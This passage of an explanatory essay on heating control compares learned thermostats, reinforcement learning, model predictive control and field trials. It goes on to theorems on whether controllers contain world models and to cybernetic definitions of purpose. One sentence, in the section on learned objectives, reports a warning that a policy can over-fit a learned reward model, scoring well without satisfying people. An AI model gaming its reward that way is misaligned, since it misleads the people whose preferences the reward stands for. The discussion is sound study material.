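Heating is better at 19.0 °C and below, and leaving the heater off is better at 21.0 °C. From 19.5 to 20.5 °C, the two actions are equally good because either one keeps the room within its limits. A thermostat that switches at any temperature in that range would therefore earn the full reward, as would the earlier thermostat with a dead band from 19.5 to 20.5 °C. The room would average about 19.5 °C with the lowest switching temperature and 20.5 °C with the highest, and heat use would differ by about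 5%. Chance events in training, or the way the program breaks ties, determine which of these policies it produces.

A designer who cares about the 5% has to include energy use in the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Space Heating*, Nagy, Kazmi and colleagues (2018) penalized both discomfort and electricity costs. In their simulation, the controller that learned action values kept the room close to the lower comfort limit.

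Once training is over, an engineer could delete all 82 values and keep only the switching temperature. This would leave an ordinary thermostat, with no sign that reinforcement learning had produced it. Reinforcement learning is a way of producing controllers, which may be thermostats, rules for setting PID gains or neural networks. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues criticize treating reinforcement learning as the successor to PID, and write that its position "must be argued rather than assumed". The amount of computation used in training is a poor reason to put it at the top of the series, since a long search can produce just a single switching temperature.

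### Policies without a model

A table works for a room with one thermometer, but it quickly becomes too large as inputs are added. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) gave their heating controllers 27 inputs, including weather forecasts and upcoming comfort limits. With only ten levels per input, a table would need 10²⁷ rows.

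They instead used actor-critic neural networks. The critic estimates action values, much like the table. The actor turns the 27 inputs into a heat-pump setting, and training adjusts it towards settings with higher estimated values. Training took 1.2 million quarter-hour steps, or 34 years of heating, which a fast simulator completed in about ten minutes.

Only the actor has to run in the building. Its three layers need 27 × 256 + 256 × 256 + 256 = 72,704 multiplications per step. This takes 22 microseconds, compared with about 4 seconds for the MPC controller in the same study.

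Such a policy is called model-free because neither network predicts the next temperature, but the training still needed a simulator. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (Boitel and Zhang, 2026) describes MPC as depending on models explicitly and reinforcement learning as depending on them implicitly, through its training environments. Only a controller that learns in the real building from the start avoids this dependence, and its early mistakes affect the building's occupants.

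### Learned models used for planning

In model-based reinforcement learning, the controller learns to predict the plant's response. Nagy and colleagues also tested this approach, training a neural network to predict the next indoor temperature from recent temperatures and the heater setting. A planner then used the network to search for good sequences of settings. The predictions were acceptable after about a week of data and almost perfect after 20 days.

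The researchers acknowledge that this controller is also an MPC controller with a learned model. They suggest that controllers called reinforcement learning more often explore deliberately to improve their models, and learn a policy as well as a model. Mulayim and colleagues call the boundary between the two methods "blurry", because some MPC controllers also learn their models and update them during operation.

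As with live MPC, a separate model helps when the target changes. In Nagy and colleagues' simulation, the planner adapted quickly to a new setpoint. The model-free controller did badly because it had learned its action values for the old setpoint. By the time it had begun to relearn them, the setpoint had changed again.

The result reversed when the researchers switched on a backup controller that overrode commands near the comfort limits. The learned model predicted badly near those limits, so the planner kept issuing the wrong commands, while the model-free controller learned a good policy.

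Reinforcement learning systems use learned models in different ways. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns a model of a game and uses it to search possible moves before each turn. Dreamer uses its model mainly to generate simulated experience for training a policy, which then acts without searching. Dreamer 4 (2025) learned in this way to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play alone. TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2 plan a few steps ahead with a learned model and use a learned value to estimate the reward after that.

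### Learned values at the end of the horizon

TD-MPC's value function corresponds to the terminal cost in the MPC problem for the example room. That terminal cost, 1.52 times the squared temperature error, stood for all the costs after the horizon. The coefficient 1.52 came from solving an equation, but a controller could also learn it from experience.

A good terminal cost allows a very short horizon. Take a horizon of one hour and the earlier cost x² + v², where x is the temperature deviation and v the extra heat above 2 kW. At 18 °C, the controller minimizes

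x² + v² + P (0.905 x + 0.952 v)²

With P = 1.52, the best setting is 3.10 kW, the same as with a long horizon. With P = 0, it is 2 kW, which leaves the room too cold, because the objective then penalizes extra heat within the hour but leaves out the benefit that comes afterwards.

Now suppose the controller has learned P = 1, about a third too low. It then calculates the best setting at 18 °C as 2.90 kW. If it repeats this calculation every hour, its total cost is only 2% above the minimum. The control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas explains this by treating the online optimization as one step of Newton's method, a procedure for solving equations that converges quickly from a nearby guess. The learned value provides the guess, and planning corrects most of its error. He describes MPC and the game-playing program AlphaZero as combining offline and online calculation in the same way.

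Liebeskind and colleagues' MPC controller had no terminal cost, so it could weigh energy against comfort only within its 24-hour horizon. When the penalty for discomfort was small, the optimal plan over that horizon was not to heat at all. The reinforcement learning controllers began heating at lower penalties than the MPC controller did.

### Three meanings of "learned objective"

In the earlier controllers, a person usually supplied the objective as a setpoint, a reference model or a cost function. A person also supplies the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, so learning a policy does not by itself involve learning an objective. "Learned objective" can mean a value function, a reward inferred from people, or an unplanned goal that arises inside a trained network.

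The controller learns a value function, which estimates how useful a state is for a goal the designer chose. The reward and the behaviour of the room determine the correct values. The number 8.1 for leaving the heater off at 18.5 °C is a forecast of reward. If the designer changes the comfort limits, the old forecasts become wrong and the controller has to learn new ones.

An inferred reward comes from evidence about what people want. Lambert writes that designers of standard reinforcement learning systems treat the reward as a fixed part of the environment, but training from human feedback replaces it with a learned reward model. People compare possible outputs, and the model learns to predict their preferences. A second training process then adjusts the policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

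For the example room, people could compare recorded days at different temperatures. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one option to the other. If they chose a day at 20 °C over one at 18 °C in 88% of comparisons, the difference in reward would be ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. An engineer would not have to decide how bad 18 °C is, but the reward would still be an estimate, and Lambert warns that a policy can over-fit to it and score well without satisfying people.

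Mulayim and colleagues inferred a cost function from behaviour instead of comparisons. Their controller, Ibex-RL, plans with a model of the house and a cost function, and it first learned both by imitating the existing heating control from its records. This imitation left the weight on temperature errors at about zero. On the controller's first day in the house, further learning raised that weight to one, while the weight on heat-pump power fell to zero, which the researchers could not clearly explain.

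The records may not determine a unique cost, because different objectives can lead to the same behaviour, as they did for the room's gain of 0.55. Learning also did not replace the designers' choices, since it updated the cost to maximize a reward that the researchers had written by hand, in which each degree of error for an hour cost $3.

A weight can also change automatically without any evidence about people. In some of Liebeskind and colleagues' reinforcement learning controllers, the penalty on discomfort rose throughout training whenever the estimated discomfort was above its target of zero:

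λ ← λ + η × (estimated discomfort − target)

The penalty λ had an upper limit of 100, and η set how fast it changed. This is integral action applied to an objective, and it suffered from windup. Some training runs started with the house outside its comfort limits, so discomfort could never be zero. The penalty rose to its limit in every run, so the learned weight was the maximum the researchers had chosen.

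The third possibility is that the network itself represents and pursues a goal that nobody supplied. Hubinger and colleagues call such a goal a mesa-objective if the network also searches for ways to achieve it. Neither a value function nor a reward model is evidence of such a goal. A learned thermostat with one switching temperature cannot represent a goal apart from that number.

### Why a frozen policy need not contain its reward

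Training uses the reward to change the policy's parameters. After training, the policy can select actions without the reward, just as a PID controller can run without the criterion its engineer used to tune it. The learned thermostat needs a thermometer and a switching temperature. It has no record of the 19 to 21 °C band or of the reward of 1 for each good step.

An observer cannot infer the reward from the switching temperature either. A reward equal to minus the squared error at the end of each step would lead to switching at about 20 °C, which was also one of the best policies under the original reward.

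The full table of action values retains more information. Once its values are correct, an engineer who also knows how the room responds can reverse the update:

r = q(s, a) − γ max q(s′, a′)

At 18.5 °C with the heater on, this gives 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. With the heater off, the room cools to 18.0 °C, and using that row of the table gives 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0. The table contains the reward in this indirect sense, but deleting the table removes the reward without changing the policy.

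A larger network may take parts of the objective as inputs. Liebeskind and colleagues' actors received the comfort limits at each step. Training covered many limits, so someone could change them without retraining. The balance between comfort and energy was not an input. The researchers trained separate networks for twelve discomfort penalties, so changing the balance meant switching networks.

A planner such as Ibex-RL must store its cost function because it uses the function to compare plans. Whether a trained controller contains its objective depends on how it selects actions, so knowing that reinforcement learning produced it is not enough to tell.

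The table answers the five questions for three possible results of training.

| Question | Frozen policy | Q-learning during operation | Planner with a learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it store? | a switching temperature or network weights | action values | a model and a cost, perhaps with a learned terminal value |
| What does it predict? | nothing, in the thermostat's case | the return from each action | the results of a plan |
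| What does it compare? | the temperature with the switching temperature, or nothing explicit in a network | the values of the available actions | the predicted costs of different plans |
| What changes in it with experience? | nothing | the action values | the model, if it keeps learning, and sometimes the cost |
| Where is its objective? | in the reward used during training | in the reward it receives after each step | in the stored cost |

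Q-learning compares only single actions, and it scores them by looking up stored numbers. It doesn't construct a sequence of heater settings or predict the temperatures that would follow.

### Trials in real buildings

Mulayim and colleagues compared MPC with reinforcement learning in an occupied house in Indiana, a detached 208 m² building from the 1920s with a heat pump and electric backup heating. The baseline was the manufacturer's own control, which followed the occupants' setpoints. Each advanced controller ran for about a month, and the comparison adjusted for the weather.

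| | Baseline | MPC | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of data | 65 | 23 | 23 |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Energy saved, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Energy saved, adjusted for the indoor–outdoor difference | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the main savings were wide, from 4.4 to 30.9% for MPC and from 2.6 to 38.4% for reinforcement learning. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. Reinforcement learning saved slightly more energy partly because it kept the house cooler, and MPC saved more when the calculation removed that effect. The occupants reported discomfort three times under reinforcement learning, first on the second day, when the house had become cold. The two tests also took place two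 winters apart.

Both controllers in the trial planned ahead. At every step, Ibex-RL and the MPC controller each solved an optimization problem over the next 24 hours, using the same form of thermal model. They differed mainly in how they obtained the model and the cost function, and in whether these changed during operation. The researchers estimate that installing the system in another house would take about nine working days with MPC and six with reinforcement learning. The evidence here that learning saves engineering time is clearer than the evidence that it saves energy.

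Fixed neural networks have also controlled the heating in real homes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) trained policies in a simulated copy of a house and installed the best one in the real house without further learning. It adjusted the water temperature and the valves of the underfloor heating, and kept the rooms within their comfort limits. This is good evidence that a fixed policy can transfer from simulation to an occupied home.

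Reinforcement learning has been tested in homes much less than MPC has. Mulayim and colleagues found four earlier field tests, lasting 43 days in total. The longest ran for 30 days in one residential module of a Swiss demonstration building, where a network trained in simulation cut energy use by 26–32% compared with a measured baseline.

Savings measured in one part of a building can be misleading, because heat flows between rooms. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, simulated a building in which an advanced controller ran a quarter of the floor area during five cold days. Heating that part cost $1.83 less, a saving of 18%. But that part was cooler than before and drew heat from the rest of the building, where the heating cost rose by $1.21. The whole building saved only $0.62, or 1.5%. They also show that all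 of the apparent saving is fictitious for a room with no outside walls when energy prices are the same throughout the building and change slowly.

This problem affects much of the published evidence. Khabbazi and Kircher report that 46 of 80 papers on trials in commercial buildings covered only part of a building, and that none of them explicitly accounted for heat from neighbouring areas. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed these 80 papers and another 24 on homes. They judged that 71% of the demonstrations used methods that could give unreliable estimates. In the rest, the average cost saving, weighted by test length, was 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings.

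Those averages combine results from MPC and reinforcement learning, and the reviewers counted only 14 papers with field tests of reinforcement learning. The averages are therefore mainly evidence that planning ahead can beat conventional control, and they do not establish that learned policies do as well.

### Simulated comparisons

In simulation, researchers can test every controller in the same building and weather. Liebeskind and colleagues did this for a 192 m² house in Brussels with underfloor heating. Their baseline was a proportional-integral controller, and they trained other controllers with SAC and DDPG, two actor-critic methods. They measured discomfort in degree-hours, where one degree-hour is one degree outside the comfort limits for one hour. They averaged the results over three two-week test periods.

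| Controller | Treatment of comfort | Energy (kWh/m²) | Discomfort (degree-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional-integral | tracks a setpoint | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC | moderate penalty | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| SAC | moderate penalty | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| DDPG | moderate penalty | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| MPC | near-strict limit | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC | near-strict limit | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG | near-strict limit | 2.76 | 12.7 |

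With the moderate penalty, the three advanced controllers used almost the same energy. Treating comfort as a near-strict limit raised energy use by 7% for MPC and by about 30% for the two learning methods. SAC used 16% less energy than the baseline with the moderate penalty and 12% more with the near-strict limit. The 16% saving therefore reflects the designers' objective as much as the method.

The comparison was not entirely equal, because the MPC controller received forecasts of the heat from people and appliances, while the learned policies did not. The baseline had no forecasts at all. About half of the discomfort under the baseline occurred in the two hours after the comfort limits changed, because it could not start heating early for the morning.

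Boitel and Zhang's results also depend on the baseline. They trained a network on many simulated heating zones to work in unfamiliar buildings. In a three-zone building, its cost was 67.9% below that of a PID controller with a constant setpoint and 14.5% above that of MPC. In a single zone with unfamiliar dynamics, its cost was 60.1% below PID's and 46.6% above MPC's. The cost combined electricity, discomfort and time spent at the heating system's limits, so these percentages don't measure electricity savings alone. The single-zone MPC controller had an exact model of the simulated zone, which would not be available for a real building.

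A simpler controller can also match MPC. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) tested TreeC, which searches for a good decision tree (a set of nested if-then rules). The resulting controller performed about as well as the best MPC controllers during the coldest period, and better than reinforcement learning and the ordinary rule-based baseline in every scenario. As with the learned thermostat, the search happened before the controller went into use.

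### Layers of one heating system

These comparisons treat the controllers as rivals, but in a building they often work together. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe four places where reinforcement learning can attach to the same heating system. They call these nested points of attachment, and some installations use more than one. In the example room, they would be:

| Use of reinforcement learning | What it sets | What it requires |
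|---|---|---|
| Tuning a PID controller | the gains K_p, K_i and K_d | access to the gains |
| Replacing the PID controller | the heater power Q | full control of the heater, and a safeguard for its limits |
| Working with MPC | the planned temperatures for the coming hours | a calibrated model and forecasts |
| Supervising a thermostat or PID controller | the setpoint | a setpoint that software can change |

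Learned policies rarely replace other controllers completely. In one energy-storage system that the review describes, a low-level controller still adjusts the learned policy's commands to respect the storage limits. Boitel and Zhang deliberately kept the PID controller. Their network changes only the thermostat setpoint, within a safe range, so it doesn't have to learn how to run the heating equipment.

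In this arrangement, the trained network and the PID controller do different jobs, so the network is not a more advanced version of the PID controller. In the example room, the network might raise the setpoint to 20 °C at 6:00, while the PID controller below it adjusts the heat supply every few seconds. The network needs the PID controller to act on its setpoints, whereas the PID controller could still follow a fixed setpoint if the network were removed.

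The Indiana house had the same structure. Both MPC and Ibex-RL planned how much power the heat pump should use, but the thermostat accepted only temperature setpoints in steps of half a degree. Each controller therefore sent the next temperature in its plan, and the manufacturer's controller ran the heat pump. The power the heat pump used sometimes differed considerably from the plan. This added noise to the data Ibex-RL learned from, because the house's response depended on the manufacturer's controller as well as the walls and the weather.

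## Where a world model first appears

Both planners in the Indiana house contained a thermal model of the building, which their software could use to simulate heating plans without carrying them out. Many writers use "model" more loosely. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the idea that minds are computations, grants that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people apply "world model" to learned simulators and video generators, and that even a plain policy can count as containing an implicit model.

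### Four things called a model

For the heated room, it helps to separate four senses of the word:

- A tracking quantity is a number that changes along with some fact about the plant.
- A stored estimate is a value for one of the plant's parameters, such as R.
- A simulator calculates what the plant would do under actions that the controller has not taken.
- A recoverable model is a description of the plant that an outsider can work out from the policy, whether or not anything inside the controller resembles it.

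The integral term of a PID controller tracks the heating needed to hold the room at its set temperature. When it is 0 °C outdoors, the term settles at 2 kW, which equals the room's heat loss. However, it combines every source of heating and cooling in one number. If visitors give off 0.5 kW, it settles at 1.5 kW, although the room still loses 2 kW. The controller also cannot use this number to work out how much heat the room would need at 18 °C.

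A self-tuning regulator can work this out because it stores an estimate of R. With R at 10 °C per kW, the answer is 18/10 = 1.8 kW. But the simple version in the example cannot predict the temperature after an hour at full power, since that also depends on C. To predict it, the program would have to store C and run the room equation on the proposed setting. Multiple-model adaptive control comes closer. It runs several versions of the room equation, but only for the heater setting it has already applied.

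Live MPC has a simulator in the full sense. In the morning example, it calculated the results of eight heating plans, of which the heater could carry out at most one.

Explicit MPC used its model only at design time, so the finished controller has no simulator. An outsider who knows the cost function and the outdoor temperature, and trusts that the stored law is optimal, may still be able to recover the model. Between its limits, the law is Q = 13 − 0.55 T. It gives 2 kW at 20 °C, so R is 20/2 = 10 °C per kW. The gain of 0.55 then implies that C is 1 kWh per °C, because the best gain for a room with twice that capacitance would be 0.70.

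### The internal model principle

In control theory, "internal model" has a technical meaning that dates from work in the 1970s, including *The internal model principle of control theory* (Wonham and Francis, 1976). A later note, *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018), states the principle that a good controller contains a model of whatever generates the signals it has to follow. Wonham calls this source the exosystem, or "outside world". For the room, it would include the setpoint and the weather.

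The principle applies to controllers that bring the error to exactly zero and still do so when the plant's parameters change slightly. A proportional controller with a constant 2 kW added by hand does not qualify, because the room settles below 20 °C if someone opens the window. A PID controller qualifies if the loop stays stable and the heater is powerful enough.

Wonham gives the integral term as the familiar example of an internal model. Suppose the outdoor temperature stays at some unknown constant value. The equation for such a signal is

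dT_out/dt = 0

The integral term, here called I, follows the rule

dI/dt = K_i e

When the error e is zero, this becomes dI/dt = 0, the same equation as for the weather, so the term can stay at whatever value the weather requires.

A different kind of weather requires a different internal model. If the outdoor temperature falls steadily by 1 °C per hour, the heating power must rise by 0.1 kW every hour. With K_i at 1 kW per °C-hour, the integral term grows that fast only if the room stays 0.1 °C too cold. A second integrator, which accumulates the output of the first, can remove this error. If the outdoor temperature followed a smooth daily cycle, the controller would need a component that can oscillate with a 24-hour period.

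Paunonen and Pohjolainen (2014), in *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation*, explain that the internal model principle divides the design into two tasks. The engineer first builds a copy of the exosystem's dynamics into the controller, then makes the whole loop stable. The requirement for this copy doesn't depend on disturbances, because, as *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) points out, reference signals alone are enough to prove it.

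The internal model in a PID loop therefore represents only that the setpoint and disturbances stay constant. It contains neither R nor C, and it cannot predict what the room would do at full power. Under the four senses above, the integral term still counts only as a tracking quantity.

The principle also depends on conditions that many controllers do not meet. According to *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, some extra condition is unavoidable because a system whose output is zero for every input contains nothing that generates those inputs. Similarly, a room that the weather could not affect would stay at 20 °C without a model of the weather.

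Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, examine a version of the principle in which the controller stops responding to the plant once the plant has reached its target. They call this a strong assumption. If there is noise and the target is a range, the controller has to keep reacting to hold the plant within it, as an on-off thermostat does. They also say that the "model" in their version is a mapping in the designer's description of the system, which they distinguish from a mechanism inside the controller.

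### The good regulator theorem

A broader claim comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, count regulation as successful when it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how much they vary. They prove that the simplest successful regulator always responds to the same system state with the same action, and they call this mapping from states to actions a model. In the example room, a table that assigns 2 kW to an outdoor temperature of 0 °C and 2.5 kW to −5 °C is such a mapping. The main objection is that a mapping from states to actions need not predict anything. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that it may even assign the same action to every state. The researcher John Wentworth, quoted in *A straightforward explanation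 of the good regulator theorem*, calls the claim "simply false" if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables, parameters or structure. Conant and Ashby accept that some equally successful regulators are not models, but consider these unnecessarily complex. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) also doubts that the theorem's premises hold in real-world settings.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that covers every good regulator, but an observer has to supply the model. Suppose the thermostat checks the room every 15 minutes and turns the heater on if the reading is below 20 °C and off otherwise. If the room starts between 19.5 and 20.5 °C, it stays there. An observer can treat "heater on" as a belief that the room was between 19.5 and 20 °C at the last check, and "heater off" as a belief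 that it was between 20 and 20.5 °C. These beliefs change correctly because 15 minutes of heating takes any temperature in the lower range into the upper one, and 15 minutes without heat does the reverse.

The observer needs the room equation to check this, and the procedure does not extract that equation from the thermostat. The theorem also assigns a model to the heater fixed at 2 kW, which keeps the room near 20 °C if the room starts there. This heater has only one internal state, so the belief assigned to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues discuss a doorstop as a similar case. They call such a model trivial and doubt that it is worth taking seriously.

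### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind set a higher standard by defining a world model as an approximation of the plant's transition probabilities, meaning the chance that a given action in one state leads to another. They prove that anyone can recover such a model from the policy of an agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals, even if the agent's training was model-free.

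The theorem is about a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a goal as an input along with the history of states and actions. A goal may require a state now, at the next step or eventually. It may also be a sequence of such requirements, or a choice between several sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of requirements in its longest sequence.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has to satisfy a regret bound:

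chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

for every goal up to depth n. The failure rate δ is 0 for an optimal agent, while δ = 0.5 allows an agent to succeed half as often as the best possible policy would. The plant must have finitely many states, all of them visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and its transition probabilities must not change over time.

A simplified room with two states, cold and warm, shows how the recovery works. When the room is cold, a quarter of an hour of heating makes it warm with an unknown probability p. Suppose the true value is 0.7, perhaps because people often leave the window open. The room starts warm, and the agent receives this either-or goal:

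- set the heater on first, and then have at most k of the next ten attempts to warm the cold room succeed; or
- set the heater off first, and then have more than k of them succeed.

The agent has to let the room become cold again between attempts. The first setting does not affect the later attempts, but it commits the agent to one of the two alternatives, so an optimal agent chooses the more likely one.

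| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Best first setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | off |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | off |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | on |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | on |

The outsider asks for each value of k in turn and sees the first setting change from off to on at k = 7. Dividing 7 by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.7. This happens to be exact, but with ten attempts the estimate can only be a multiple of 0.1.

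A less capable agent gives a less precise answer. With δ = 0.5, either setting is acceptable for k = 6 and k = 7, because the less likely alternative still has more than half the chance of the other. The change can therefore come at 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8. In general, the error is at most

√(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Ten attempts correspond to a depth of 21, and with δ = 0.5 the error is at most 0.20. With a hundred attempts, this limit falls to 0.06. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model encoded in its policy if it meets the bound for very long goals. Repeating the procedure for every state and action recovers all the transition probabilities.

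Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every goal depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough to recover accurate probabilities, although results from a small artificial environment are limited evidence about larger ones.

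The theorem shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. An engineer could, in principle, compute the right first setting for every goal and store the answers in a table. The table would satisfy the regret bound, and an outsider could recover p from it, but the controller would only look up answers, without simulating anything.

### Agents concerned only with the next step

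However, Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent's goals all concern the state immediately after its first action, even an optimal policy places no useful limits on what the transition probabilities could be.

For example, suppose the cold room becomes warm at the next step with probability 0.7 if the heater is on and 0.1 if it is off. An agent that wants the room to be warm then turns the heater on. It would do the same if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.2, or 0.02 and 0.01. An observer can therefore infer from its choice which action is more likely to warm the room, but not the two probabilities.

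Such an agent may still contain a model. An MPC controller with a one-hour horizon, for example, stores the room equation and runs it on each possible setting. The proof shows only that good performance on next-step goals is not evidence of a model, so an engineer would have to look inside the controller to find one.

### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always knows the state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

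If the agent randomizes, the outsider looks at which first setting is more likely for each k. The failure rate must be below 0.5, because an agent could toss a coin between the two alternatives and get at least half the best possible chance of success without knowing anything about p. Below that limit, the error still shrinks towards zero as the goals become longer, though the guarantee is weaker than for an agent that never randomizes.

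The extension to hidden states is more surprising, because it covers an agent with no working thermometer. After the first setting, this agent can switch the heater on and off at random. The goals have no deadline, so the ten attempts will eventually happen, and the number of successes depends only on p. To choose the first setting well, the agent needs to know p but not when the room is cold.

This works because the goals refer to the true state of the room, so the agent may achieve one without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result can fail if the goals refer to observations instead. If a broken thermometer always shows 20 °C, the best policy for producing particular readings doesn't depend on how the room behaves, so nobody can recover that behaviour from the policy. The result might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly. The extension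 is therefore weak evidence about a real controller, which usually has deadlines and can judge its success only from its sensors.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The goal with ten attempts has 1,024 alternative sequences, one for every order of successes and failures, while the new method uses only two at a time. For instance, the agent might have to choose between three successes in a row and a single failure. With p = 0.7, their chances are 34% and 30%, so an optimal agent chooses the three successes. Four successes in a row have only a 24% chance, so the agent prefers the single failure to those. Together, these two choices show that p lies between 0.68 and 0.72.

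### Why a thermostat falls outside the theorem

A thermostat with a single setpoint has no input for a goal, but someone could still apply the procedure to it, starting with a warm room. The thermostat would leave the heater off for every k. At k = 10, leaving the heater off commits it to more than ten successes in ten attempts, which is impossible, so no regret bound with δ below 1 can hold for it. The procedure would estimate p = 1 for every room, whatever the true value. A dial for changing the setpoint would not help much, since it lets someone ask for a temperature but not for a goal that either of two sequences of events would satisfy.

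No one could infer R or C from the thermostat's rule, because the same switching temperature works in any room that the heater is powerful enough to warm. Richens and colleagues mention the roboticist Rodney Brooks's proposal that the world is its own best model. This describes the thermostat well, since the thermostat measures the room's temperature instead of predicting it.

An outsider can learn more from the heater fixed at 2 kW. If they know that this setting holds 20 °C when it is 0 °C outdoors, they can calculate R from it, as they can from the stored MPC law.

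| Controller | Model inside it during operation | What an outsider can recover from its rule |
|---|---|---|
| Heater fixed at 2 kW | none | R, if the setting is known to be right |
| On-off thermostat, designed or learned | none | neither R nor C |
| PID controller | a tracking quantity | neither R nor C |
| Self-tuning regulator | a stored estimate of R | the estimate of R |
| Live MPC | a simulator | R and C, if the cost is known |
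| Explicit MPC | none | R and C, if the cost is known |
| Model-free policy for many goals | not necessarily any | the transition probabilities, if the policy meets the regret bound |

Which controller first has a world model therefore depends on what "world model" means. An outsider can recover part of a model even from the fixed heater, which has no feedback. The first controllers with an internal tracking quantity are those with an integral term, and the first to store an estimate of the plant is the self-tuning regulator. In the strict sense, a world model is something the controller uses to compare actions it has not tried. Live MPC is the first controller with such a model, leaving aside exact dual control, which is rarely practical. An explicit MPC law lacks one, even though it heats the room in exactly the same way.

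## Definitions that judge a system by its behaviour

Live MPC and its stored copy heat the room identically, so a definition can distinguish the two controllers only if it refers to their internal workings. Several definitions of purpose, optimization and agency do not refer to internal workings, so an observer can apply them using records of the temperature and the heater, and some knowledge of how the room responds.

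### Purpose as negative feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it had to forecast where an aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. A general account of purpose grew out of this work. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classify behaviour by an object's inputs and outputs and deliberately leave out its structure:

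- Behaviour is any change in an object relative to its surroundings.
- Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for its output.
- Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object has a definite relation in time or space to something else.
- Purposeful behaviour is teleological if negative feedback controls it, so that the remaining distance from the goal corrects what the object does.
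- Teleological behaviour is predictive if it allows for where things are going. Its order depends on how many paths it has to allow for.

A cat shows first-order prediction when it runs towards where a mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower must predict the stone's path as well as the target's.

Not every machine has a purpose in this sense. People build clocks for a purpose, but a clock's hands do not move towards any final condition. A torpedo that steers towards its target does have a purpose. The paper doesn't mention thermostats, although the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had used one as an example in 1917 when discussing a nearly identical view.

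Under this classification, the on-off thermostat and the proportional controller are teleological but not predictive. A PID controller is first-order predictive because its derivative term makes the heater respond to where the temperature is heading. MPC with a weather forecast is second-order because it predicts both the weather and the room's temperature. An adaptive controller gets no separate grade because the classification has no category for learning. The grade of a reinforcement learning policy depends only on its behaviour, so a learned policy that behaves like an ordinary thermostat gets the same grade as the thermostat.

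The heater fixed at 2 kW is harder to classify. Rosenblueth and his co-authors write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but they also describe purposeful behaviour without continuous feedback, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast to correct once it has begun. The snake sees the frog before striking, though, while the heater never receives a signal from the room.

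Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, raised the difficulty of identifying a machine's goal without tacitly relying on human purposes. In the example room, the proportional controller has a setpoint of 20 °C and a gain of 2 kW per °C. It holds the room at 19.05 °C when it is 0 °C outdoors and at 18.81 °C when it is −5 °C, so an observer who takes the resting temperature as the goal will get the setpoint wrong. The temperature at which the heater shuts off is the right answer for this controller, but the stored MPC law shuts the heater off at 23.6 °C, although its designer wanted 20 °C. No single rule for reading the goal from the behaviour works for both controllers.

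Rosenblueth and Wiener complained in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, their reply to Taylor, that there was "little, if anything, in our paper to which he does not emphatically object". One of their examples, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, is a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if a mechanism were steering instead of a person. Wimsatt later observed in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'* that Taylor and other critics had mainly attacked the black-box assumptions, which means the argument was already about whether a system's inner workings matter.

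### Optimization as an improbable outcome

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, judged optimization by its results. As *The ground of optimization* summarizes the definition, optimization is a process in which part of the world ends up in a state that ranks high in an agent's preferences but was unlikely to arise spontaneously. The measure of this improbability is the bit. If p is the chance that an outcome at least as good would have arisen anyway, then

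optimization power = −log₂ p

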